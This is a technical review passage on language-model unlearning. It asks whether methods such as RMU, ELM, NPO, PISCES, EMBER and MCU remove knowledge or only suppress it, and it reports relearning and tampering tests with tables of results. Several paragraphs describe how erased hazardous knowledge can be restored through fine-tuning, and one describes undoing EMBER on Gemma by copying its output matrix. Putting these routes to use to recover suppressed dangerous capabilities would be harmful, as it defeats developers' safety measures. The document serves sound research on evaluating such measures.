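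The objection matters little for some requests. A publisher who wants a model to forget a novel has no particular interest in preserving harmless uses of the novel, and a company that makes a chatbot for children may be glad to lose everything about guns. The objection matters most for safety, where developers often want to erase subjects that defenders need. *ConceptGuard* excludes explicit bioterrorism and other inherently malicious subjects, so its results concern harms such as fraud and disinformation, for which losing the whole concept would be hardest to justify.

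Choosing a narrower target might reduce this damage. ELM's prompts contrast an expert in bioweapons with a novice, but a developer could replace the novice with a biologist to try to separate harmful from harmless knowledge within the subject. CRISP tries to do this by suppressing features on dangerous texts and keeping them active on harmless ones. This can work if the harmful use needs facts that the harmless use does not, such as the steps for making a particular toxin more stable.

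A harmless request often needs the same facts as a harmful one. Somebody who can explain how a phishing email deceives its victims knows most of what it takes to write one. A model that gives the explanation but refuses to write the email still contains the knowledge, and has only learned to tell the two requests apart. The reference model trained on refusals did this, and it achieved better separation than any of the four unlearning methods. A model can therefore score high on separation without having lost any knowledge, and a user who disguises a harmful request as a harmless one could still get the answer.

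## Whether the knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Unlearning can remove knowledge from a model or only suppress it, and a test may not distinguish the two, because a model that still encodes a fact but no longer outputs it can score as badly as one that has lost the fact. By the strict standard, which ROCR fails, knowledge is removed only if the weights carry no trace of the correct answer. The distinction matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anybody can then train the model further.

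If an unlearned model answers paraphrases or new question formats well above chance, it still holds the knowledge. Failure in every format doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because training may have blocked a step that all the formats depend on. RMU, for example, scrambles the model's vectors in an early layer and leaves the weights of all later layers untouched, so any facts stored in those later layers are still there, however badly the model answers. Hong and colleagues found that concept vectors were almost unchanged after gradient ascent and NPO, which suggests that text-based objectives also leave knowledge in the weights.

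### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a relearning test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They take facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year *Pac-Man* came out (1980), and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both sets, fine-tune the model on $T$, and test it on $V$. Since the facts in $T$ don't help the model work out those in $V$, if training on $T$ brings back facts in $V$, those facts must still have been in the weights.

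A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose the score of the right answer to question $i$ is $g\,s_i$, where $s_i$ is how strongly the weights store the fact and $g$ is a gate that all the facts share. If unlearning sets $g$ to zero, it suppresses every answer, and training on $T$ raises $g$ again, which also brings back the answers in $V$. If unlearning instead sets every $s_i$ to zero, training on $T$ restores only the facts in $T$.

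A third possibility is that each fact has its own gate $g_i$ and unlearning closes them all. Training on $T$ would open only the gates for $T$, so $V$ would stay hidden and the result would look like removal. Recovery is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, but a lack of recovery doesn't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger give the same warning about facts hidden in separate places.

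The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. Three of their datasets cover facts from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. They used prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and the final test. They then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining by the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. On the dates, accuracy on $V$ still returned to a high level after they applied RMU strongly enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

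The fourth dataset, random birthdays for invented people, gave a different result. The model first had to learn these birthdays through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to guessing if the model originally knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. If so, results on TOFU, where the model also learns about invented authors through fine-tuning, may exaggerate how well a method removes ordinary knowledge.

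Two checks support the test. In the first, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$, so training on $T$ reveals very little about $V$. In the second, the researchers taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have held them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The model had to keep other people's birthdays during unlearning, which should have favored suppressing facts person by person, and the test still detected the suppressed facts.

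### PISCES and EMBER after relearning

Facts about one concept tend to explain each other, so independent facts are hard to find in concept-level erasure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore adapted the test. They took the Wikipedia article on each erased concept, removed any text that contained answers to their test questions, fine-tuned the edited models on the rest, and asked the same open questions as before. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

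| Method | Gemma 2 2B: after erasure | Gemma 2 2B: after relearning | Llama 3.1 8B: after erasure | Llama 3.1 8B: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 102.3 |

PISCES resisted relearning better than ELM and RMU did, and unlike its lead in forgetting, this lead is larger than the margins of error on both models. But relearning still raised accuracy to more than half of its original level on both models, so PISCES had suppressed much of the knowledge rather than removed it. MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did on Gemma, probably because it had damaged that model too badly for a short round of training to repair. On Llama, which MEMIT damaged less, all the knowledge returned.

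The adapted test may also favour PISCES, which never trained on the articles used for fine-tuning. ELM and RMU used those articles as their forget sets, so fine-tuning on them directly reverses the earlier training. The facts in the articles are also related to the test questions, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from new learning or inference. Fine-tuning the original model on the same text would have shown how much.

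Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned on a small set of paragraphs about each concept and tested with multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%. Their scores are plain accuracies, so they are not comparable with those for PISCES. A measure that works for both is the share of the lost accuracy that relearning restores:

$$\frac{A_{\text{relearned}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}} .$$

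Correcting for guessing would not change this fraction, because the correction cancels out. The fraction is 43% on Gemma and 63% on Llama for PISCES, and 83% on Gemma and 104% on Llama for ELM. The next table gives the same fraction for the EMBER experiments.

| Model | Method | After erasure (%) | After relearning (%) | Share of loss restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (originally 84.4) | RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 77 |
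| | RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 40 |
| | CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 82 |
| | CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 44 |
| | SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B (originally 73.3) | RMU | 43.4 | 56 | 42 |
| | RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 47 | 39 |
| | CRISP | 32.9 | 55 | 55 |
| | CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 42 | 29 |

On Llama, adding EMBER roughly halves the share of erased knowledge that returns after RMU or CRISP. On Gemma, it barely changes that share for RMU, and the final score is lower mostly because the initial erasure is stronger. Combining SNMF and EMBER edits both the MLP layers and the token embeddings, and the score then recovers by only about six points on either model. Suslik and colleagues conclude that methods that first locate a concept and then edit it are inherently harder to reverse than fine-tuning.

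Gemma models edited with EMBER still contain an intact copy of what it erased. Gemma normally uses one matrix both to read tokens and to score the next token. EMBER changes only the values used for reading, because even small changes to the output values badly damaged the model's text. Somebody who knew this could undo the erasure by copying the output matrix over the edited one. Ordinary fine-tuning did not undo the erasure this way, so a model can have a low relearning score while the information is still in its weights.

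### Why ELM looks more durable in its own test

Gandikota and colleagues also tried to reverse ELM by fine-tuning, but recovered much less of the lost accuracy. Training on the original forget texts raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.7% to 42.2%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%, compared with 44.3% before unlearning. Fine-tuning therefore restored 36% of the loss for biology and 13% for cybersecurity, compared with the 83% and 104% that Gur-Arieh and colleagues' figures imply for ELM.

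One would expect the opposite, since Gandikota and colleagues did not filter answers out of the training text. The subject matter may explain part of the difference. Golf and Harry Potter appear in many pretraining documents, so models probably store them more redundantly than details of virology. ELM was also trained on far less text in the PISCES comparison, which may have made the forgetting shallower.

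Gandikota and colleagues' fine-tuning was probably also weaker than Deeb and Roger's. They trained on prose, tested with multiple choice, and describe no search for the best settings. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, kept the best result from six passes through the data, and found that training on complete multiple-choice questions recovered the most. With an even more extensive search, they also restored the knowledge in a RepNoise model, which is meant to resist fine-tuning.

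A better attempt at recovery might succeed where an earlier one failed, so the high figures for ELM are more informative than the low ones. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ranked eight methods by how well they balanced forgetting with preserved ability. ELM came second. Gradient difference came seventh, mainly because its models no longer wrote fluently. Che, Casper and colleagues recovered suppressed knowledge in models from all eight methods.

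### Gradient ascent and NPO on the same test

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the text-based baseline on Llama 3.1 8B that the PISCES and EMBER experiments lack. They followed Deeb and Roger's procedure, with 80% of the facts in $T$ and 20% in $V$, and added a retain term to gradient ascent and NPO. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning, then after relearning.

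| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 | 46.1 → 64.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |

NPO's forgetting is almost entirely reversible. Relearning restored 99% of the lost accuracy on cybersecurity, 88% on dates, and slightly more than all of it on biology. The excess on biology may be noise, since $V$ has only about 29 biology questions, or the result of practice with the question format. RMU's forgetting was less reversible on biology, but unlearning biology with RMU lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 45.5%, while NPO lowered it to 51.9%.

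No experiment compares NPO directly with PISCES or EMBER after relearning, but all three studies include RMU, which allows a rough indirect comparison. On Llama, NPO was about as easy to reverse as RMU, or easier, while PISCES and the EMBER combinations were clearly harder to reverse than RMU alone. This suggests that feature edits withstand relearning better than NPO. It does not suggest the same of ELM, whose forgetting reversed at least as fully as RMU's in the PISCES comparison.

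### Why forgetting reverses, and what resists

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the outputs of the MLP layers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on the forget texts. Unlearning changed mainly these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. According to their approximate theory, the share of the change in component $k$ that relearning reverses after $n$ steps is

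$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change in the first, it has reversed less than 5% of the change in the second. The dominant components act like the shared gate in the simple model above, because many texts depend on them, so training on $T$ also repairs them for $V$.

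Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the model's vectors before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to make its changes through the remaining components. The strongest version combines MCU with a loss that pushes the MLP outputs to be orthogonal to their original values, and with an existing technique that filters dominant components out of the gradients. It lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point. After relearning, its accuracy was 31.6% on cybersecurity and 26.4% on biology, compared with 57.1% and 66.7% for NPO. Most of the improvement came from the existing filter. On cybersecurity, the filter lowered accuracy after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2%, and MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points.

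This version does not define a concept. Like RMU, it takes its target from a set of forget texts and acts on the model's internal vectors. A method can therefore resist relearning because of where it makes its changes, whether or not its target is a concept. This may also be why PISCES and EMBER resist relearning.

MCU's low scores are also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components hold details specific to individual texts, so training on $T$ does not consistently help restore $V$. But the scores would also be low if each fact were still stored and suppressed separately. Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger form of relearning, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its internal vectors. This raised MCU's accuracy on cybersecurity by only 2.9 points, compared with 33.4 points for a model unlearned with gradient ascent.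 However, this attack also trains only on $T$, so the result does not show whether the facts in $V$ are gone or suppressed one by one.
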